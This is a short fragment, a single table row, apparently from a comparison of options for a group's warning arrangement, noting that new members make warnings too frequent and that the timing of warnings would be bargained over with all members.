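| New members make the warnings too frequent to be useful | Bargaining over when to warn, now with all members | Existing membership and direct lines |
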